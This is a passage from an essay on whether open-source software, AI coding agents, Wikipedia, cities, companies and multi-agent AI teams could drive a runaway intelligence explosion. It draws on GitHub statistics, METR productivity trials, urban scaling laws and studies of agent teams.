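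Dorner and colleagues were surprised by this and doubted their data. Half the projects in the database had no activity records, and the number of new projects fell sharply in 2011 for no reason they could find. Their method of removing errors may also have created part of the decline. They discarded a project's figures for any month when it had more than 26 contributors, 708 commits or 553,097 new lines of code, so a project that grew past these limits dropped out of the count in its most active months. This removed more than a third of all the code, including Linux and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. They also cite a study of a larger archive that found exponential growth for over 40 years, though that archive includes personal websites and many duplicates.

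The decline after 2013 is therefore doubtful, but neither data set shows the accelerating growth the essay predicted. The curves for code and contributors also have nearly the same shape, which suggests that open source grew by attracting more programmers, not by making each one more productive. If the number of contributors had stayed fixed at any point in those years, they would have added about the same amount of code every month, so total code would have grown linearly, which is the power law with r = 0.

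### GitHub in 2026

Open-source development changed greatly once AI agents started writing code. These systems can take an instruction, edit many files, run tests and submit the result with little supervision. Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site, and GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) describes a record year.

| Year to 30 September | Commits | Merged pull requests |
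|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.0 billion | 402 million |
| 2025 | 12.9 billion | 538 million |
| 2026 | 34.3 billion | 1.3 billion |

According to GitHub figures reprinted in Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom*, agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests in September, up from 17 percent in March. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before someone merges it into the project.

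The monthly figures are more dramatic. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* gives 1.4 billion commits in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. The number doubled in about four months and then more than doubled again in roughly one. (GitHub announced the August figure on the 20th, so it may describe an earlier month, but the doubling time would still have shortened.)

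Most of this activity is not open source. Public projects accounted for about 18.5 percent of contributions in 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* for that year. But public contributions more than doubled, from 1.12 billion in 2025 to 2.5 billion in 2026, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of the 2026 figures.

New users account for only part of the rise in public contributions. GitHub had more than 180 million developers in 2025 and more than 225 million in 2026, and public contributions per developer rose from about 6 to about 11. At the 2026 rate, 180 million developers would still have made about 2 billion contributions. The average is crude because many accounts contribute nothing, but it suggests a break from the years when open source grew mainly by adding developers. It is much less clear whether the software improved at the same rate.

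### METR's trials with open-source developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested whether AI tools speed up skilled programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

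The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces, which can distort studies that count lines or commits. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

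| Who estimated it | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers had used the tools for months and still believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They knew their own code extremely well, and their projects had demanding standards, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows down programmers in general.

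METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) reported in February, favoured AI this time. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

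By then many programmers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join, even though METR paid them to work on tasks they chose, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial was therefore missing the tasks on which AI helped most. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and is redesigning the study.

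Taken at face value, an 18 percent reduction in time lets a developer finish about 22 percent more tasks, which is useful but far from runaway growth. The estimate also predates the mid-2026 surge on GitHub, which was driven by considerably more capable agents. The finding that programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them is still the most relevant, because most of the newer evidence about open source comes from surveys.

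### From lines of code to working software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used activity records from more than 100,000 GitHub developers instead of surveys. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active people in the same week a year earlier, before the newer tools had spread. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

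| What they counted | After adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a numbered version that a project packages for people to use, so it is closer to something of value than a line of code is. Seventeen times as much code led to only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet, and the data don't show which.

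Commercial software shows a similar pattern. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies and found that agents increased the amount of code by 30 percent without a statistically significant rise in releases, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review the code, decide what belongs in a project and prepare releases. They model each stage of production as combining the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other.

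A simplified example shows what this implies when the number of contributors stays fixed. Suppose a single stage combines code with human reviewing, and both matter equally at the start. Let x be the amount of code compared with the starting amount. If the same people keep doing the same amount of reviewing, the output of the stage is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

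where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent, and even an infinite amount of code does no better than that. The equal weights are invented, but changing them only moves the ceiling. If code had nine-tenths of the weight, unlimited code would a little more than double the output.

A community with a fixed number of people could write more and more code without its software improving much faster, because people still have to review the code. The software would improve much faster only if the tools also sped up the reviewing or took it over. Lines of code are now a poor measure of progress, although they are easy to count.

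### The burden on maintainers

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, do most of the reviewing. Automated tests save them less work than one might hope. METR asked four maintainers of three well-known projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them which patches came from AI. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the automated tests. They would also have rejected about a third of the human patches that had gone into the projects, and METR adjusted for this. Some of the AI patches did not fix the problem at all. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, well behind the models of late 2026.

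In an October 2026 survey by the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, maintainers estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports a figure of 31 percent for large projects. Among maintainers of large projects, 64 percent said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. In projects with more than 50 contributors, burnout had replaced code quality as maintainers' main worry. The submissions often look clean but don't fit how the rest of the project works, and a reviewer may notice this only after reading them closely.

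GitHub's data are more favourable. In February, people merged 83 percent of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with 86 percent of other pull requests. By September, @IT reports, the figure for agents was 90 percent, while the figure for the rest had barely changed. The survey's findings and GitHub's can both be true, because GitHub's figures appear to include private projects and people who accept the work of their own agents, while a maintainer of a popular project has to judge code from strangers. But the September figure may also mean that agents have improved, and the survey can't rule that out because it measured impressions.

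InfoCom's *Η AI μειώνει τον χρόνο συγγραφής κώδικα, αλλά επιβαρύνει τους συντηρητές* (2026) reports that respondents to the same survey estimated that AI had cut their time writing code by 52 percent on average, but their time discussing proposed changes by only 19 percent. METR's first trial is a good reason to doubt the exact numbers. The difference between them is more believable because it agrees with what Demirer and colleagues found in activity records.

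The survey also gives some support to the idea of a self-improving community. Two-thirds of respondents said they spent the time they saved on technical debt, meaning old shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Fixing those makes the next improvement easier, which is the feedback the 2005 essay relied on. And 77 percent of maintainers use AI themselves, for example to summarise complicated code or catch bugs, so AI is also helping with the slowest stage.

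### Applying the tests to open source

Open source is close to Vinge's second route, through networks and their users, but it does only one kind of intellectual work. Writing better compilers does not make a community of programmers better than the best humans at history or biology. The best argument that open source passes the superhuman test is that nobody could have written all of it alone, or could even read it all, but every successful collective system produces more than any one member could.

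Open source has a stronger case for passing the runaway test than Engelbart's laboratory did. Improvements spread at once because anyone can download them, and people can merge a change within days. The doubling time for commits shrank in 2026, and a feedback loop is a plausible cause. The independent projects that gained contributors fastest included vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, which are programs for running AI models. If programmers make these more efficient, the same computers can run more agents, which can help improve the programs further. In Ord's equation for automated research, this raises A while C stays constant.

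However, the acceleration in 2026 depended heavily on outside input. GitHub linked it to better AI models and to agents that can work for days, and many of the models its users chose came from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Campbell (2026) reported in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* that GitHub also had to add 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage during the year, and still had an outage when traffic exceeded its capacity. Some of the efficiency gains surely came from open-source work, but nobody has separated those from the gains due to better models and more machines.

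Counting commits also overstates how much existing software helps developers write better software. A compiler that is 30 percent better can help with the next compiler, but seventeen times as many lines of code may only mean seventeen times as much to maintain. Releases are a better measure, and nobody has shown that their doubling time is getting shorter.

People are the other outside input. Open source trains some of its own programmers, because anyone can learn from its code, and 71 percent of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey agreed that AI had made it easier to start contributing. Those new skills are partly the system's own gains, but the people still come from elsewhere, and many of them contribute as part of a paid job. From the 1990s until AI tools arrived, the growth of open source seems to have depended on a rising supply of these people. Open source therefore fails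 the runaway test for that period, and the evidence from 2026 is not enough to change the result.

The prediction test is easier to settle, because open-source software changed how companies and governments work without making wages, populations or elections impossible to forecast with ordinary models. Forecasts about open source itself have failed more than once, but they covered only one industry. The exponential growth that Deshpande and Riehle measured stopped a few years after their data ended, at least in the database they used, and GitHub ran short of computing power in 2026 because activity rose so fast.

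### If agents did most of the contributing

Agents already open a large share of pull requests, so they may soon contribute most of the code. But if people still reviewed everything, projects would improve only a little faster even if agents submitted ten times as much code, as in the example with a fixed number of reviewers.

The runaway test could have a different result if agents also reviewed the code and decided what to release, because the slowest part of the process would then improve along with the rest. The generation time could fall from weeks to hours, and the number of workers would depend on computing power instead of on how many people wanted to help.

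Whether the agents counted as part of the open-source system would still depend on who trained their models. They would count if open-source projects did the training, because the system's own gains would have produced them. If the agents relied on ever better models from outside companies, open source would be speeding up because those companies were, and any runaway improvement would be theirs.

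A convincing test would hold computing power and the number of people constant and measure how long the projects take to double something users care about, such as a program's speed or the range of tasks it can do correctly. If that time kept getting shorter over several doublings, the 2005 blogger would have been right about the feedback. By then, however, the ordinary people the blogger expected to take part in the singularity would be doing very little of the work.

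## Online platforms, companies and cities

Vinge's second route to a singularity was a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, and he thought the beginnings were already visible in 1993. His example was USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the web, where the people who ran computers asked one another for help. He suspected that the computer systems of the day would have become too complex to keep running without this "group mind". He wanted people to use the whole Internet in the same way, as a combined human and machine tool. The biologist Lynn Margulis had pictured life on Earth as a data processor, and Vinge thought the Internet was repeating the pattern a million times faster, with millions of people as its components.

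He did not explain how anyone could tell that a network had woken up. USENET users solved problems that most of them could not have solved alone, but often because someone with a question reached someone who already knew the answer. Connecting people this way saves a lot of work, but it doesn't obviously create a new mind. A superhuman collective would have to think better than its most capable members.

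### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* separates three things that "superhuman" could mean. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
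- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

According to *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current systems include Google and the physics profession, so an organisation would not qualify merely by being the best in the world. He uses the early twenty-first century as the baseline because humanity's collective intelligence has grown enormously since prehistory, and modern civilisation might qualify if compared with the Stone Age.

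Good's standard is lower because a group has to outperform only the most capable person. But the group has to do so even at work that nobody knows how to divide into parts.

### Companies as superintelligences

Some writers think companies already qualify. Quiet Babylon's 2013 essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* makes the claim in its title. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", describes a corporation as a badly designed artificial intelligence that uses people as components and passes information down its hierarchy well but up it poorly. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* includes the company's computers in the system. On this view, a group of people with its information technology has goals and great power to achieve them, and it works hard to become more capable.

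Ted Chiang argued in a BuzzFeed article that the ruthless AI Silicon Valley fears resembles capitalism. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts that companies and a future AI could both pursue a goal while ignoring what people value. Facebook's employees know that its users enjoy meeting friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He denies that the resemblance is evidence about whether a superintelligent machine is possible. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one. The comparison is also about motives rather than intelligence, since a company can be indifferent to human welfare without being cleverer than its employees.

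*Are corporations superintelligent*, an explanatory article, gives the better reply on intelligence itself. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because those jobs can be split into parts small enough for one person. No number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. A group can therefore do more than any of its members and still be unable to have an idea that is beyond all of them. Muehlhauser made the related objection that companies are less versatile than people. No company is the world's best at all of composing, proving theorems and writing novels.

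The physicists are a thought experiment, and a company could avoid their limitation by hiring Einstein. Its deepest idea would then be only as good as Einstein's, so the company would match the ablest person without surpassing them. To pass the superhuman test, its members would have to produce ideas together that the best of them could not have had alone.

### How well groups of people think

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the basis for measuring general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether the same is true of groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. A single factor accounted for more than 40 percent of the differences between groups. It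 was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or to that of its most intelligent member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and shared speaking time more equally.

Others dispute this. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data and found little support for a general factor. The same year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, while equal turn-taking made no difference. Woolley and several co-authors responded in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and the way members worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

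Whoever is right, these studies explain why some small groups do better than others, but they don't test groups against the ablest person alive. A chess match in 1999 did. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the Internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the reply. Microsoft hosted it, each side had a day for every move, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Four young players recommended moves. One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, combined the best analysis from the public forum with her own, and voters followed her recommendation on nearly every move from the tenth to the fiftieth.

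Kasparov won after 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Most of the voters would have lost to him within an hour, so the crowd played far better than its average member. The improvement seems to have come mainly from the forum and from Krush, who picked out good ideas that might have lost a plain vote. Even with strong advisers, chess programs and plenty of time, the crowd failed to beat the best individual player at a single game, though it was at a disadvantage because Kasparov could read its discussions.

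### Wikipedia against the three tests

Wikipedia is a better candidate for Vinge's network than a chess match, since it covers nearly every subject and has lasted 25 years. It contains far more than any person could know. But its rules forbid original research, so editors may report only what reliable sources have already published. If a group of them proved a new theorem on a discussion page, Wikipedia could not include it until someone else had published it. Its editors compile knowledge superbly, but these rules prevent Wikipedia from passing the superhuman test, which requires much more than compiling.

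Wikipedia is relevant to the runaway test because it once had a strong feedback loop. More articles attracted more readers, some readers became editors, and the new editors wrote more articles. Each doubling of the English edition took about a year or less until early 2006, and later doublings took longer.

| English Wikipedia grew from | to | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 articles (March 2005) | 1 million (March 2006) | 1 year |
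| 1 million | 2 million (September 2007) | 1½ years |
| 2 million | 4 million (July 2012) | Nearly 5 years |
| 4 million | 8 million | Unfinished after nearly 13 years, with 7 million in May 2025 |

The number of editors fell first. About 51,000 people were making at least five edits a month to the English Wikipedia at the peak in 2007, but only about 31,000 were by 2013, when the decline levelled off. In *The Singularity Is Not Near*, a play on Kurzweil's title, Bongwon Suh and colleagues (2009) compared the slowing Wikipedia to a population running short of resources, since the obvious topics already had articles. Newcomers also met more resistance. Other editors undid about 10 percent of the changes made by once-a-month editors in 2003, and about 25 percent by 2008.

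In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues (2013) put more weight on that resistance. During the boom, volunteers had built semi-automatic tools to deal with vandalism. The tools worked, but they also made it easy to reject well-meaning beginners, who then left. In this case, a system's improvements to its own methods weakened the process that had made it grow.

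Even without that mistake, Wikipedia would probably have failed the runaway test for the same reason as open source before AI tools. Its boom depended on a rising supply of people from outside, at a time when the Internet was gaining users quickly. Bots that repair formatting or revert vandalism save editors time, but mostly on upkeep.

Wikipedia also fails the prediction test. It ruined the market for printed encyclopedias, which surprised their publishers, but economists and demographers kept using the same models as before.

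### Output and city size

Cities have a much longer record than online platforms, and one group of physicists and economists found mathematics in it that leads to a singularity. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, compared cities of different sizes and fitted a simple rule:

$$Y = Y_0 N^{\beta}$$

N is the population, Y is some total for the whole city, such as wages or road surface, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, a city with twice the people has twice the total. They found values of β above 1 for things that depend on people meeting, and below 1 for things that people share.

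| Quantity | β | In a city twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| New patents (United States) | 1.27 | 2.4 times as many |
| Serious crimes (United States) | 1.16 | 2.2 times |
| Total wages (United States) | 1.12 | 2.2 times |
| Housing (United States) | 1.00 | 2 times |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
| Petrol stations (United States) | 0.77 | 1.7 times |

They then supposed that a city spends its output on keeping its inhabitants, at a cost of R per person each year, and on adding new ones, at a cost of E each. That gives

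$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}N^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}N$$

When β is above 1 and output exceeds upkeep, growth follows the power law, slowed slightly by upkeep, and is singular. If β is 1.15 and upkeep is negligible, each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the last, and the population reaches infinity after roughly ten times the first doubling time.

No city has the resources for that. In the theory, growth would stall and turn into collapse unless a major innovation changed the constants and restarted the curve. Larger cities also reach the next crisis sooner, so the innovations have to come faster and faster. But if every restart let the population grow by the same factor and the constants stayed similar, the crises would get closer together and converge on a finite date.

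Companies appear to have a β below 1. In *Scale* (2017), West reports that their sales rise less than proportionally with their size. Growth then slows until output only just covers upkeep, much as an animal stops growing. Companies also die, which cities rarely do. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 listed North American firms and found that, whatever their age, about half disappear within roughly ten years, usually through a merger.

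Two studies seriously challenge the city results. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways, and found that many of the exponents were close to 1 or depended on where the boundary lay. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi 2011) found that American data could not distinguish the power law from other curves. In one of these curves, output per person rises with the logarithm of population, N, so total output is proportional to N log N. Ord used this case to show that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. The singularity in the theory may therefore come from the choice of curve.

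Another problem is that the exponents come from comparing different cities at one time, while the growth equation follows one city over many years. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy (2018) studied traffic delays in 101 American cities and found that individual cities did not move along the curve fitted to all of them together, so a small city that doubles in size need not come to resemble one that was already that large.

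Cities also depend heavily on outside input. Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues (2019) used Swedish population records to study why larger cities have disproportionately high total wages. About half the effect arose because highly productive people move to large cities. A city that grows richer this way is like the firm that hires more inventors.

### Hanson's city-ularity

In 2010 Hanson used cities to mock the idea of an intelligence explosion. His post *Is the City-ularity Near?*, which appears in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, starts with land prices. In 2002 the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion, by his figures more than a quarter of the value of all land in developed countries. The land was valuable because of how the city was organised, since people pay to be near the people they expect to find there. Yet nobody fully understands how New York works, and the city developed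 around older technologies such as horses and typewriters.

Hanson imagined some brilliant people discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a far better city, everybody moves in, and the designers collect trillions. They use the money to find a better theory, then build a war machine and enslave everyone else. Hanson asked whether the most important cause in the world is therefore to make sure that friendly people find the theory first.

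He thought not, because no such theory exists. Cities, and in his view minds too, work well by "getting lots of details right", and their parts depend on one another too closely for anyone to redesign the whole at once.

Hanson's parody is a good argument against the idea of a single grand insight, but its comparison of cities with minds is weaker. The planners of a new city have to persuade millions of people to move there. They also can't copy New York, change one street and see within minutes whether the copy does better. AI developers can do something like that with a program, so thousands of small improvements could accumulate quickly without a deep theory. Hanson's argument is therefore better evidence about how improvement happens than about how long it takes.

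### Is the next intelligence explosion social?

While Hanson used cities to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, use them as its model. They call the picture of one titanic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Past intelligence explosions did not come from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe.
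2. Large language models learn from the written record of all this, so they inherit a social kind of intelligence.
3. Even a single model reasons socially. When DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work on hard problems, they produce something like a debate between different points of view, and strengthening the debate improves their accuracy. Training that rewarded only correct answers made models more conversational.
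4. The next explosion will therefore come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and intelligence will grow "like a city".

The third step is the most surprising, and it is based on experiments. They suggest that good reasoning needs disagreement, but not that it needs many separate minds, because the debate takes place inside one model, which a company can train, store and copy as a unit. A machine with this kind of internal debate could still start Good's chain of better machines, and so could a research institute made up of many programs.

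Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" to mean the appearance of a new and larger unit of thought, such as a literate state, rather than a chain like Good's. The gaps between their examples shorten, from millions of years for primates to thousands for writing, but they do not argue that each step caused the next to come sooner, so they mostly change the definition. Yudkowsky had already objected to this move in 2008, when people told him that humanity was already self-improving. He wrote that using farming to feed more inventors and rewriting one's own code may turn out to behave alike, but that anyone who wants to argue this must first admit that the two are different.

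Their broader point still holds. If much of what people call intelligence lies in organisation, a single program with a slightly better design may gain less than Yudkowsky expected, and rules aimed only at one giant machine would miss much of what matters.

As early examples, they cite OpenClaw, an open-source platform for building agents that persist on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network for such agents. In Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic called Moltbook the first agent ecology to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. He wondered what would happen once agents had a currency or began paying people to do tasks. Moltbook is evidence that many agents can talk to one another, but not that they think better as a group than individually.

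### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

A much more impressive example came in September 2026, when agents at OpenAI settled a famous problem that had been open for about 90 years. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians also call this a singularity, but in a different sense. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem.

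Unlike Kasparov's opponents, the agents together did what the ablest individuals had failed to do, but it is hard to say how much their number contributed. They ran on a new model, stronger than any OpenAI had released. Only about 100 agents had been needed to solve a related problem, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that result, and passed useful insights from one group to another. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026) reports that Noam Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, gave the teamwork less than 10 percent of the credit. He had no evidence that the job needed 10,000 agents, because repeating it with 1,000 would have cost too much.

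*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents working alone with agents working in teams, a comparison that OpenAI did not make. The agents were built on a fairly small model and had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up graphics-chip code. The teams had a shared forum and no manager. One task, scored out of 100, was to turn a difficult proof into a form that a computer can check.

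| Agents on the proof task | Score |
|---|---|
| Average agent working alone | 3.5 |
| Best of 100 agents working alone | 19.0 |
| Average team of ten | 23.2 |
| Best of ten teams of ten | 54.8 |

An average team of ten agents beat the best of a hundred agents working alone, which shows that a group can get further than its ablest member could by itself. On another task, doubling an agent's working time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score by less than a point, while giving it a partner for 6 hours raised the score by more than five. Yudkowsky had remarked in his debate with Hanson that a hundred times as many people achieve much less than the original group would in a hundred times as many years, but these agents gained more from a partner than from extra time, at least over a day's work.

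But larger teams did not keep improving. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by between 8 and 30 percent. Adding a manager to a team of ten made it worse. They explain the advantage of separate teams with a formula for the best of N independent attempts:

$$\text{expected best} \approx \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

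Here μ is the average score of one attempt and σ is the typical spread around it. Teamwork raises μ, while repeated attempts give more chances of a lucky high score. The benefit of extra attempts shrinks quickly, and going from 100 to 10,000 adds only about 1.3σ to the best score. By the same formula, if the ten thousand physicists worked separately, the best of them would be less than four standard deviations above the average, and adding another ninety thousand would barely raise that figure.

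A single stronger agent can replace a team. On the proof task, one running on GPT-5.6 Sol outscored a team of ten weaker agents. Some studies also find no advantage in teamwork once they account for the extra computing. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team and a single agent each completed 74 percent of a set of simulated household chores, even when the team had two to three times as much computing. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams beat single agents but took more than three times as long and gained most on easy tasks. Wang and colleagues, however, found the largest gains on tasks where single agents rarely succeed, so the effect seems to depend a good deal on the task.

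Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows one way that groups can fail to use what their members know. Researchers divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. An agent that had all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on most models chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, because they based their decision on what everyone already knew. Human committees fail in the same way. Groups running on Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, got about 85 percent right, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

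Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas, whereas a crowd of 50,000 chess players disagrees about which move to play. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game together gave their part of the project the same name.

The runaway test depends on how much faster research goes when a lab adds agents, which is λ in the equation for automated research. Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as economists find for people. At 0.6, doubling the speed of research takes about three times as many agents. The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that extra agents mostly finish work sooner, and that their gains on harder problems grow no faster than the logarithm of their number. If research as a whole behaved like that, λ would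 effectively be zero and no number of agents could start a runaway.

Naam's evidence comes largely from scores on fixed tasks, which flatten near the maximum however capable the agents are. Research has no maximum score, and producing a better model sooner is itself a gain. Ord's range therefore seems the more useful guide for now. It leaves a runaway possible, but only if the extra agents can keep up as new ideas in AI get harder to find.

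## Enhanced people and copied minds

Companies and cities are limited to the minds their members already have. Other routes to superhuman intelligence would change the minds themselves, by joining people to computers, selecting embryos for intelligence, or copying a person's brain into a computer. None of these routes requires a self-improving program.

### Chess teams of people and computers

Vinge hoped that tournaments for teams of people and computers would do as much for intelligence amplification as ordinary tournaments had done for chess programs. Such tournaments were later held in "freestyle" chess, in which players may consult any computer during the game. The largest events were a series of eight tournaments between 2005 and 2008, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

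doc.surf's *Advanced chess* recounts how an amateur entry with expertise in chess software finished ahead of grandmasters. *The Rise and Fall*, an account of these human-machine teams, quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good method beat both a very powerful machine alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse method. The human steered the game towards openings that suited the program and decided which program to trust when several disagreed.

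Then the programs outgrew the help. By 2024 they had been too strong for human partners for years, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), and even the choice between rival programs had passed to another program. Stockfish, one of the strongest, has a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, as Jacobs reports in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. By the standard rating formula, a player 800 points weaker can expect about one point from a hundred games. (The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.)

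A human partner who improves a weak program's decisions can make a better program's decisions worse, even if the human's skill stays the same. Suppose a program makes 100 important decisions and gets 20 wrong. Its human partner corrects half of the mistakes but also overrules one in twenty of the good decisions. That fixes 10 decisions and spoils 4, so the team does better than the program alone. If a better program gets only 4 wrong, the same partner fixes 2 and spoils about 5, so the program would do better alone.

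### Experiments on people working with AI

Something similar happened outside chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but significantly worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

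Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creative work, according to MIT Sloan. Josh Clark's summary of the research, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024), gives the example of spotting fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, and giving people the final say made the results worse.

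These experiments are now dated, since the papers that Vaccaro and colleagues covered appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. METR's later trials with programmers did not measure what the AI would have done alone, so they cannot show whether the human was still adding anything. The GitHub data of Demirer and colleagues are also ambiguous. Code grew far faster than releases, perhaps because people were doing something essential that agents could not, or perhaps because people were just slow.

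Vinge considered wiring computers into the brain. He thought a link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. Adding a link without giving up any existing sense would be far harder, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, with the electrodes in place while the brain grew around them. But a faster connection would not keep a person useful unless the brain itself improved. Freestyle chess players could already read a program's move off a screen in a second, but they eventually lacked the ability to judge it.

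### Choosing one embryo in ten

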